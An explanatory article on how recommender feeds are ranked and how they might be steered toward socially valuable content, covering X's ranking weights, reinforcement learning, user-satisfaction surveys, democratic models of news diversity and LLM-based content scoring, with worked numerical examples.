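# Recommender systems optimised for socially valuable content, and disagreement over what is good

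## How feeds are ranked and where values enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. Such systems fill the feeds of social networks, the home pages of video sites, news apps, music services and online shops. Most of them rank items by engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Researchers and some platform staff have explored whether these systems could instead favour socially valuable content, meaning news, constructive discussion, wholesome material, or anything else that is good for users or society by some stated standard. This is partly an engineering problem, but engineers can't easily settle the rest because people disagree about which sources and values deserve promotion.

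Early recommenders relied on ratings rather than engagement. According to *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, one of the first asked readers of the Usenet discussion forums in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix also began with star ratings. But few people will rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to what users do anyway, such as clicking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history. A click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, and the two can differ. A clickbait headline, for example, can attract clicks but waste readers' time. Engagement has nonetheless stayed dominant, even at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, partly because a system with no engagement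 has no users.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

Most large recommenders share one basic design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version, drawing on co-authors who build such systems at Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules, and the rest pass through four stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, which gives a working example of each stage.

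The system first gathers candidates. The pool may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely, so a fast, rough method cuts it to between a few hundred and a few thousand. In the version X (2026) documented in May, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another represents the user's history and every post as lists of numbers, then retrieves posts from accounts the user doesn't follow whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors.

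For each candidate, a model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X's model predicts fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, pressing "not interested" and reporting it.

The third stage combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which the system orders the candidates:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = Σ wᵢsᵢ

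Each sᵢ is a signal, usually one of the predicted probabilities, and each wᵢ is the weight the platform gives it. Signals can also measure things other than behaviour. Stray and colleagues list source credibility and whether an item tends to inspire people among the signals that platforms or researchers have used.

Finally, reranking changes the order or content of the feed after the platform has computed its ranking. The earlier steps score each item alone, so ten posts on one subject could take the top ten places. Reranking compares items with one another. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of X's August 2026 code release, describes several such adjustments. The score of an author's posts is halved with each further appearance, down to a minimum of a quarter of the original. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their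 score. A separate component then moves similar posts apart, which somewhat lowers the total score.

### What a weight decides

The August release also contained the working weights. A predicted like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing the post by copying its link 20. "Not interested" counted −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take the action, not the number of other people who have taken it. X's developers explained this in a correction the next day, after some readers had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so a report needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score.

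The example below compares two candidates for one user's feed, a post written to provoke outrage and a report from a local newspaper. The weights are X's from August, and the probabilities are invented.

| Behaviour | Weight | Outrage post | Local report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| **Score** | | **0.36** | **0.20** |

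The outrage post scores 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.36 and the report scores 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.20, so the outrage post ranks higher. Replies contribute 0.30 of its score. Cutting the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the same as a repost, lowers the outrage post to 0.12 and the report to 0.16, which reverses the order. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 1.8.

The model's predictions were the same in both rankings. More accurate predictions could not determine whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 1, because that depends on how valuable replies are, and replies include both thanks and abuse. Keeping the existing weight and setting it to zero are also choices about how much replies should count.

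A more direct way to get the same result is to add a fourth signal that measures how much useful local information an item holds. If the report scores 0.9 on this signal and the outrage post scores 0.1, then with the reply weight back at 5, any weight above 0.2 on the new signal puts the report first. In its simplest form, aiming a recommender at socially valuable content means adding a term like this one, which requires people to define the signal and choose its weight.

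Platforms revise these choices often. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the weights Twitter published in 2023 made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered worth 75. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. He also noticed that the formula was missing from the code itself, because Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it kept them separately. The 2026 weights may have already changed too. Mick, a user who read the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight for a like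 from 0.5 to about 0.7.

Designers also choose which behaviours to predict. The 2023 formula apparently did not predict how long a user would pause on a tweet, and Narayanan approved, since people stare at things they would never endorse. X now predicts it. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the company's owner, said that X was building models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Predicting completed reading might favour the local report, but predicting viewing time might equally favour footage of a car crash.

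A score determines where an item ranks in one user's feed, but it is a poor guide to the item's total reach. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan pointed out that their audience could grow by less or more than that, because users react to what they see and the system then learns from their reactions.

### Planning beyond the next click

Stray and colleagues call most deployed recommenders "myopic". These systems rank items by the user's predicted immediate response to the next batch, and the sum above has no term for later responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) can remove this limit by training a system to choose actions that maximise reward summed over time.

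Its vocabulary is small. The state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment, such as recent history and the time of day. An action is the item, or set of items, that it shows. The reward is the number that the system receives after each action and learns to maximise. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The discount factor, written γ and lying below one, is the weight that each later step gets compared with the one before. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

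r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on.

Suppose the reward in the two-post example is the ranking score. Showing the outrage post earns 0.36 today but leaves the user tired of the app, so the next two visits earn 0.05 each. Showing the local report earns 0.20 today and 0.20 on each of the next two visits. A next-click ranker picks the outrage post. An RL system with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values the outrage post at about 0.45 and the report at 0.54, so it picks the report. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.40 and 0.35, so it picks the outrage post. Choosing the discount factor is therefore also a judgement about how much the user's later visits matter.

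Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a recommender optimise for longer-term results, but it does not change the goal. If the reward is engagement, the system pursues long-term engagement, which Stray and colleagues say was the main use of RL up to 2022. They saw promise in other rewards. A recommender could balance viewpoints over weeks instead of within one screen, or order lessons so that each prepares the learner for the next. Partnership on AI suggested paying a panel of users to answer surveys frequently and using RL to improve the survey results. RL is hard to apply in practice because such a system usually learns from records of what users did under an older recommender, and because users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change.

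### The proposal and an early objection

In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* argued for redirecting recommender systems. It was addressed to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where effort and money do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think, to need less supervision from the user, and to carry less risk of traumatic or manipulative content. One of their examples was a monthly summary of how much time the user had spent on politics, sport and education, with a way to set a preferred split.

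They argued that the work mattered partly because people spend so much time on the big platforms, which they put at roughly 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov expressed very low confidence in these figures. The pair relied more on the claim that the work would give researchers practice on problems they would meet again in aligning far more capable AI. They also warned that a control for reducing anger could be used to increase it, and that some anger is warranted, such as that over the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The anger in the outrage post in the example above might be warranted too.

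Two years later both men co-authored *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which widened the aim from users alone to "users, system designers, and society as a whole". It studied changes that large platforms had already made and found that they followed a common routine. Staff identify a kind of content they want more or less of, find a way to measure it, usually with a classifier trained on human labels, and adjust the recommender accordingly. The paper raised a concern about who identifies the content, because problems that designers and their friends can see get attention, and the designers' own moral views get built in.

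Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a more basic objection to the 2019 essay. He found its evidence of harm thin: two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and cognition that did not single out recommenders. Without a clear problem to fix, he argued, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt, and the enormous scale of these systems magnifies an effect that could be good or bad. He also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff.

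Vendrov conceded the point about evidence, and a note added to the essay in October 2021 describes the evidence as "quite weak and speculative". But he stood by the conclusion, replying that some changes would probably be good whether or not recommenders were doing harm. His examples included optimising for users' considered judgement in hindsight, letting users state their wishes in ordinary language, and opening the systems to outside researchers. Shah answered with stories in which each of these backfires. In one, people reflecting on their habits reject everything frivolous, and the product becomes too dull to use. In another, people use a search box that understands ordinary language to ask for proof that their opponents are terrible.

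Real interventions have produced surprises like those in these hypothetical stories. The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues describes an American study in which people paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised on political issues. In an attempt to replicate it in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which used a different measure, two weeks away instead worsened attitudes between ethnic groups, apparently because some people met members of other groups mainly online.

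The same review probably has the best answer to Shah, though it does not name him. A recommender has to optimise something. The rule "Do not promote falsehoods" excludes some items but does not determine which of the remaining thousands to show. A designer who declines to define good content therefore still defines it, by default, as whatever the current weights reward. This seems right, and it means there is no neutral starting point, but it is not enough to predict the direction in which a particular change will shift the feed.

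A study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), used a survey to score each person on 19 basic values, then compared the posts in their algorithmic feed with those from accounts they had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's own values. This provides a measurement, which the 2019 essay lacked, of the gap between what the system promotes and what its users say they care about. The gap does not by itself show that users are harmed, and closing it has its own risks. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, warned that a feed reordered by stated values could do little more than echo its user's tastes.

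Shah and Vendrov were arguing about three separate questions at once. The first is whether engineers can steer a feed toward chosen content, by weights, reranking or RL, without the proxy drifting away from what it stands for. The second is whether the change does any good, judged by a measure other than the one the system was maximising. The third is whose standard of good applies when users, companies, publishers and governments want different things. A platform could show ten times as much local news and leave its users no better informed. Even if it informed them very well, it would still owe an explanation to the user who came for football clips and to the newspaper missing from its list of trusted sources.

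## Turning an idea of good content into a number

Most attempts to build a signal for good content define it as what people choose, what they approve of on reflection, what benefits them whether or not they ask for it, or what citizens need to know for democracy to work. Philosophers' theories of welfare divide along similar lines. Some equate a good life with getting what one wants, and others with getting what one would want if calm and well informed. Objective-list theories hold that things such as health and knowledge are good for anyone, while hedonists count only how experiences feel.

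### What people choose

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. By this standard, a click or ten minutes of viewing is evidence that the user wanted the item, and nobody else's taste overrides the user's. But the inference works only if people choose what they want.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when people's behaviour doesn't reflect what they want. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without noticing. A host who goes by behaviour refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

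In one model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, it does not regain it during that session. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

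A session therefore has two parts. The part the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v − W per item. The overrun, when only impulse keeps the user there, lasts p/(1 − p) items and loses W per item. Adding the parts gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and a user who expects a negative benefit stays away.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session is five items long and is worth 2.5 to the user. Suppose the platform tries two redesigns that each lengthen the session to six items. A more absorbing series raises q to 0.83 and the user's benefit to 3, while more compulsive clips raise p to 0.5 and cut the benefit to 1.5. A platform that measures session length records the same improvement both times. If it keeps raising p, sessions reach 7.5 items at about p = 0.71, where the benefit is zero, and the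 user quits altogether just beyond that point.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When a platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. This also holds when more compulsive content is more valuable, although a moderate amount of it can then be best for the user. The platform they model has no profit motive and aims only to make people happy, so handing it to a charity would not fix the problem, and neither would a browser extension that reranked the feed using the same behavioural data.

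In this simple model, items are random draws from one pool and the user's tastes never change. The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the user's reflective preferences are the real ones, which someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might dispute.

Richer behavioural data can fix some failures. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials, including a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app. That study found that low-quality articles often drew many clicks but that readers tended not to finish them. Measuring completion would catch that kind of clickbait, but it would not help in a case like the crisps, which the guest finished.

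### What people approve of on reflection

One remedy is to ask people. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does this. Beneath some videos, the app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears only after the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Because questions interrupt viewing, Kuaishou shows them in about 0.5% of views. Viewers respond to fewer than 2% of them, so Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

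A prediction model has to extend those few answers to everything else. Kuaishou's engineers pair videos that got better and worse answers, and train one branch of the ranking network to score the better one higher. The training penalty for each pair is

−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is the score of the video with the better answer, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ converts any number into a probability between zero and one. When the scores are equal the penalty is 0.69, and when the better video leads by 2 it falls to 0.13. The engineers keep this branch's training separate from the rest of the network, since the far more plentiful records of viewing would otherwise swamp the answers.

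They then use the branch to adjust the main model, which does the ranking. The method, direct preference optimisation, comes from chatbot training. It adds a penalty that shrinks as the main model's preference for the satisfying video over the other grows relative to the satisfaction branch's preference. Training continues while the app runs, so new answers take effect quickly.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of its traffic, in two parts of its service. The share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%, and users forwarded about 2% more videos. The average number of days users returned in a week rose by only about 0.04%.

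These gains are small, though on a service of this size they affect many people. It is less clear what improved. Li and colleagues found that viewers who called a video satisfying in the questionnaire also engaged with it more than usual, and they take this as evidence that the answers are valid. But the questionnaire exists to correct behavioural data, so answers that matched behaviour perfectly would add nothing. The answers are useful when they differ from behaviour, as when somebody watches a video to the end and then regrets it.

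The timing of the question also matters. Li and colleagues base their question on the theory of experienced utility, which measures welfare by how an experience feels as it happens, and they distinguish it from questionnaires about people's values. Their measure is therefore closer to hedonism than to reflective approval. People are asked while the experience is still going on. If they were asked the next day, they might answer differently, and probably even fewer would reply.

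Another problem is response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a video reaches 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% like it and 4% answer the question, and 1,000 light users, of whom 40% like it and 1% answer. Then 72% of the answers are favourable (36 of 50), although only 60% of the audience liked the video. The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each answer by one over the probability of getting it. Each heavy user's answer then counts 25 times and each light user's 100 times, which brings the estimate to 60%.

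The correction works when response rates depend on something the platform can observe, such as how often a person opens the app, but fails when they depend on the opinion itself, for instance if annoyed viewers swipe away without answering. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that uses such weights, but the training formulas they give for their own system contain none.

Another approach is to ask people what they want in general, before they see any content. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, built a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles for research and let subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. They found no research on news recommenders that used such ratings, and few metrics for whether recommendations match them. They relied largely on reading the recommendations, which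 they called "taste-testing" and did not find entirely satisfactory. They also worried that giving readers more control might make the news they receive less informative.

### What is good for people whether or not they ask

That worry assumes that some news is worth having even for a reader who would decline it. Economists call something a merit good if a society thinks people should have it regardless of how much they would choose to buy. Richard Musgrave introduced the concept in the 1950s, and common examples are schooling and vaccination. In a feed, the equivalent might be a science lesson, a reminder to sleep or a report on the local water supply, and the signal has to come from someone other than the user.

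Stray and colleagues compiled their list of goods from AI ethics documents, the BBC's research with its audiences, well-being metrics and several philosophical traditions, then revised it after consulting about 40 members of Partnership on AI. They did not claim that the list was universal, and its entries conflict. For example, if a system could infer that a user had an eating disorder, and research showed that dieting videos made the illness worse, withholding the videos the user asked for would protect their health but override their choice. Making the inference at all would intrude on their privacy.

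Social scientists have well-tested questionnaires for aspects of well-being such as life satisfaction and loneliness. But a questionnaire gives one score per person every few weeks, and ranking requires a score for each item. If a user feels lonelier in June than in May, any of several thousand posts might be responsible, or none. Designers therefore often judge the content itself instead, looking for material that seems wholesome.

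Sentiment is the easiest such property to measure. Standard software scores a text from −1 for strongly negative wording to +1 for strongly positive wording. A feed that favours high scores will be more cheerful, but it will also demote obituaries, flood warnings and reports of abuse in care homes, while promoting advertisements for payday loans. The score measures the mood of the words, which is weak evidence of whether the text benefits the reader.

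Written guidelines can capture more of what people mean by good content. YouTube's quality principles for children's videos favour material that encourages learning, curiosity and creativity, and mark down material that is heavily promotional or sensational. Raters can grade a sample of videos against such guidelines, and a model trained on their grades can then score the rest. YouTube's list of low-quality traits also includes videos that are "deceptively educational", whose titles promise lessons the videos do not contain. This is a typical proxy failure. Once a platform rewards signs of learning, producers can add those signs to videos that teach nothing, so the guidelines also have to list such videos as low quality.

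Most people accept that parents and teachers can decide what is good for a six-year-old, which gives guidelines by age their authority. Nobody has the same authority over adults, and it is unclear how much adults would resist having someone decide for them. A second test by the Japanese news app in Holzleitner and colleagues' review limited some users' recommendations to articles that met a quality standard, defined with the help of experts. Responses to the adverts around those articles improved, including among readers who came mainly for entertainment. This shows that quality can be commercially worthwhile, but not that it improved readers' lives.

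### What a democracy needs

A feed could satisfy every user and still leave a country unable to govern itself, if nobody saw the news or no two people saw the same news. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that what makes a news recommender good depends on one's view of democracy, and develops three versions of a good recommender.

In a liberal democracy, citizens mainly need to know enough to vote, and may otherwise read what they like. A liberal recommender follows their interests, including entertainment such as cat videos, provided that the choices are really theirs and that news of a serious crisis still reaches them. Helberger sees a use for filter bubbles here, as "expertise bubbles" that help specialists to specialise. A participatory democracy expects citizens to take an active part in public life, so its recommender gives a fair picture of society's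 main groups and nudges readers of celebrity news towards some politics. In a deliberative democracy, people form their opinions by encountering opposing ones, so its recommender uses data about each reader to find arguments that the reader has not yet faced.

Critical theories of democracy, which Helberger touches on more briefly, would give the most room to marginalised voices. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, set all four models side by side and state what each asks of a list of recommendations. In simplified form:

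| Model | Topics | Shared news | Tone | Viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close to the user's past reading | Not needed | Any | Any |
| Participatory | Beyond the user's past reading | Yes | Some emotion | In proportion to how common they are |
| Deliberative | Any | Yes | Neutral | Equal shares |
| Critical | Any | Any | Emotional, rousing | Rare ones favoured |

The models conflict in almost every column, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none inherently better. They leave the choice to each media organisation, and note that most current recommenders follow the liberal model although nobody decided that they should. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) objects that this research draws on too narrow a set of theories, mostly liberal and deliberative. It argues for including agonism, the view that conflict between opponents is a permanent and healthy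 part of politics. An agonist might want to recommend a fierce exchange that a deliberative editor would make less prominent.

Once an organisation has chosen a model, it can use RADio to measure how well a list fits. The method compares two distributions of some feature, such as which political parties the articles mention. Q is its distribution in the recommended list. The article in place r gets a weight of 1/r, because readers often stop before the bottom. P is the distribution in whatever the list is compared with, which may be all available articles, the user's reading history or another user's list. The score is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

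D(P, Q) = √[H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The entropy of P is −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose half of the available articles mention party A and the other half party B, and a list of three articles mentions A, A and B, in that order. The weights by position are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so A gets 1.5 of the total of 1.83, or 82%. The entropies are 1 for the available articles (P), 0.684 for the weighted list (Q) and 0.926 for the average of the two (M), and the score is √(0.926 − 0.500 − 0.342) = 0.29. If the same three articles appear in the order B, A, A, A's share drops to 45% and the score to 0.04.

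RADio applies this formula to five features. Calibration compares the topics or difficulty of the list with the user's history, and fragmentation compares the news stories in different users' lists. Activation concerns emotional tone, representation concerns viewpoints, and alternative voices concerns how often minorities are heard. Computer scientists commonly measure diversity only by how different the items in a list are from one another. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity, and calls the kind RADio measures normative diversity. A list that mixes football, recipes and horoscopes can score well on descriptive diversity.

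Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on MSN News records from late 2019. Four neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 for representation, meaning that the parties in their lists roughly matched those in the available articles. Picking articles at random scored 0.26. Under the critical model, higher divergence is better, so random selection did best on this measure. They call that conclusion "moot" and say that an organisation with critical aims would need a better recommender.

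Part of the problem comes from the formula, which measures how far two distributions differ but not in which direction. If 70% of the available articles mention party A and 30% party B, a critical editor might want a list with the shares reversed. That list scores 0.34. A list that mentions only party A, the opposite of what the editor wants, scores 0.41. The editor can avoid this by making P the reversed distribution and aiming for a low score. A high score alone is hard to interpret, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) treats scores between 0 and 1 as neither good nor bad in themselves. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a recommender that samples articles toward a chosen distribution, however, aims for large divergence from its Danish news data, on the grounds that parties and tones are already unevenly spread in those data.

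The features are also crude. Emotional tone is the strength of the sentiment score, regardless of whether the sentiment is positive or negative. In the MSN test, a "minority voice" meant any named person whom the software could not match to a Wikipedia page, a definition that Vrijenhoek and colleagues call largely oversimplified. The formula treats two left-wing parties as if they were as far apart as the extreme left and the extreme right. If the available articles are one-sided, a list that mirrors them gets a perfect score. The researchers suggest comparing lists with an outside standard instead, such as other publishers' output or the parties' shares in government.

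### Steering a list toward a target

RADio measures lists without changing them. A method called NAILS, from Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjusts an existing recommender toward a target mix of categories without retraining it. For each article, it takes the probability that this user will read it and computes

new score = probability × (target share of the category ÷ current share)

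then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose sport makes up 40% of what the recommender favours across all users and the editors want 20%, while opinion makes up 5% and they want 10%. The method halves every sport score and doubles every opinion score. A reader with probabilities of 0.30 for a match report and 0.10 for an opinion column now gets 0.15 and 0.20 before rescaling, so the column moves ahead. For a keener fan with 0.60 and 0.05, the match report still wins by 0.30 to 0.10. The editors' target thus changes the whole site's output while each user's tastes still count.

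Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. One target was the mix of categories in the candidate lists its editors had drawn up, and the other gave every category an equal share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older technique that builds each list one article at a time to fit the target. They measured the gap between the recommendations and the target with another divergence score, which is zero for a perfect match and, unlike RADio's, has no upper limit. With the editorial target, CaliRec cut the average gap in users' top ten articles from 3.8 to 0.5, while the version of NAILS that always picks the highest scores cut it only to 3.4. With equal shares, CaliRec got to 0.03 and NAILS to 3.2.

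NAILS looks much better on the total across all users, coming out ahead on the editorial target. Both results can hold because a site can reach 10% opinion content overall by showing everyone a little of it or a few people a lot. A participatory or deliberative editor, who wants citizens to share the same news, should care about each reader's list, while a publisher checking its overall output might be content with the total.

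Moving the rankings toward the editors' mix slightly improved how well they predicted clicks, while moving them toward equal shares generally made the predictions worse. But the editors' mix is only a proxy for what editors think readers should see, because it may partly reflect what was cheap to produce that week. It is also measured by category, and a category such as "news" includes both investigations and gossip.

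### Scoring the text itself

To make finer distinctions, a system must be able to tell a careful argument from an insult. For years the usual tool has been a text classifier. Its makers define the quality they want to detect, and several people label thousands of posts using that definition. For moral outrage, the labellers might check whether the writer is reacting to a perceived wrong, sounds angry or disgusted, and blames somebody. A model learns which patterns of words go with which labels, then scores any new post from 0 to 1. The makers test the model on labelled posts that they kept out of its training.

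Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse and conflict, has built classifiers for "bridging attributes", qualities that might help people with opposing views get along. These include compassion, curiosity, nuance, reasoning, respect and personal storytelling. Each score estimates the probability that a reader would see that quality in the text. A ranking score would give reasoning and compassion positive weights and outrage a negative one. The classifiers respond to wording, so a courteous, well-organised falsehood can score higher than a furious post about a real injustice.

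Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, make this much easier. The definition goes into a written instruction and the model returns a score, with no training on labelled posts. Testing against human labels is still necessary. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, report such tests for YouTube videos, and the accuracy varies a good deal with the quality in question:

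| Quality | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Political leaning, from 0 to 100 | Correlation of 0.92 |
| Topic | Precision 72%, recall 73% |
| Conspiratorial or extreme content | Precision 62%, recall 88% |

Precision is the share of the videos flagged by the model that people also flagged, and recall is the share of the videos flagged by people that the model also flagged. For conspiratorial or extreme content, the model finds most of the videos people flagged, but 38 of every 100 videos it flags are ones people did not.

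That standard is itself unreliable. The two people who first labelled the 300 test videos for this quality had an agreement score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a third person settled their differences. Better software might bring the predictions closer to the third person's verdicts, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the first two.

Precision also depends on how common the quality is. Suppose a classifier catches 88% of constructive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 posts in 1,000 are constructive, it flags 88 correctly and 45 wrongly, for a precision of 66%. If only 10 are constructive, it flags about 9 correctly and 50 wrongly, and precision drops to 15%. When a feed promotes posts for a rare quality, most of them will therefore be mistakes, including some popular but mediocre posts, unless the classifier is very accurate.

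An LLM can also do the ranking. Ghasemian and colleagues gave three LLMs summaries of the last ten videos in real American viewing histories, and YouTube's 30 suggestions for what to watch next. In one prompt, they asked for the best match to the history. In the other, they also asked the models to widen the range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The main results cover right-leaning histories, which made up most of the data.

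In YouTube's own order, a problematic video outranked an ordinary one 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Under the matching instruction, the figure was 61% with GPT-4o-mini, 62% with Qwen3.8 and 50% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the longer instruction, it fell to 43%, 29% and 24%, in the same order. The longer instruction's lists fitted users' recent topics less well than the matching instruction's, though still slightly better than YouTube's order did. Its request for wider views had less effect. Political variety near the top of the list was greater than under the matching instruction but not detectably greater than in YouTube's own order.

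Even an instruction to match a user's history does not specify whether topic or political slant matters more. In a separate test, Ghasemian and colleagues used made-up histories to force models to choose between the two. On abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos on the same topic first, even when the videos took the opposite side. On elections, they tended to favour the user's own side without being instructed to.

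These results measure only how the models reordered lists, since nobody watched the new lists. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels for problematic videos, including those used to judge its own rankings. Those labels had 62% precision, so some of the videos that moved down were probably harmless. Experiments with real users of feeds that rely on such scores are needed to find out whether the error matters in practice.

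### Five items, four feeds

The four standards can give completely different results for the same material. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main shopping street to cars, and a resident who opposes the closure opens an app with five items to show. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Predicted viewing (seconds) | Predicted chance of "satisfied" | Quality grade (out of 10) | View on closure |
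|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of an opponent shouting at the mayor | 95 | 0.35 | 1 | Against |
| Puppy compilation | 80 | 0.75 | 5 | None |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 60 | 0.85 | 9 | None |
| Column in favour of closure | 25 | 0.50 | 7 | For |
| Shopkeeper's case against closure | 20 | 0.60 | 6 | Against |

The first three columns of numbers give a ranking directly. For democracy, suppose a deliberative editor wants 40% of the weighted list to favour closure, 40% to oppose it and 20% to be about something else. RADio's formula applies to a whole list, so the editor looks for the order that diverges least from that target.

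| Place | Choice | Reflection | Benefit | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shouting clip | Repair lesson | Repair lesson | Column for |
| 2 | Puppies | Puppies | Column for | Shopkeeper against |
| 3 | Repair lesson | Shopkeeper against | Shopkeeper against | Shouting clip |
| 4 | Column for | Column for | Puppies | Puppies |
| 5 | Shopkeeper against | Shouting clip | Shouting clip | Repair lesson |

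The editor's order has a divergence of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the order based on viewing time. But swapping the shopkeeper and the shouting clip leaves the score unchanged, because both count as "against". A classifier for reasoning would put the shopkeeper ahead of the shouting clip, as in the table. The puppies and the repair lesson also tie, and predicted viewing time breaks that tie. This puts the repair lesson last, although it is first in two other feeds.

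Each column also depends on choices made within its standard. If the benefit feed ranked items by sentiment instead of the quality grade, the puppies would probably come first. A liberal editor would also appeal to democracy, but would reject the 40–40–20 target and let the resident watch the shouting clip.

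## How reinforcement learning pursues a chosen goal

A platform that has chosen a measure of good content can add it to the ranking score without using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when what people see today affects how they respond later. For example, a resident who reads a clear account of a street closure may open the follow-up next week, while one who is shown five clips of people shouting may stop opening the app.

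### Recommendation as a decision process

Researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process. It combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor described earlier with a transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that a user in state s moves to state s′ after the system shows item a. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next. Real recommenders only approximate this, because they can record clicks but must estimate boredom or trust.

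The value of showing item a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards. If the choice of item does not affect the user's next state, the second term is the same for every item. Planning ahead then has no benefit, and the system does best by picking the item with the highest immediate reward.

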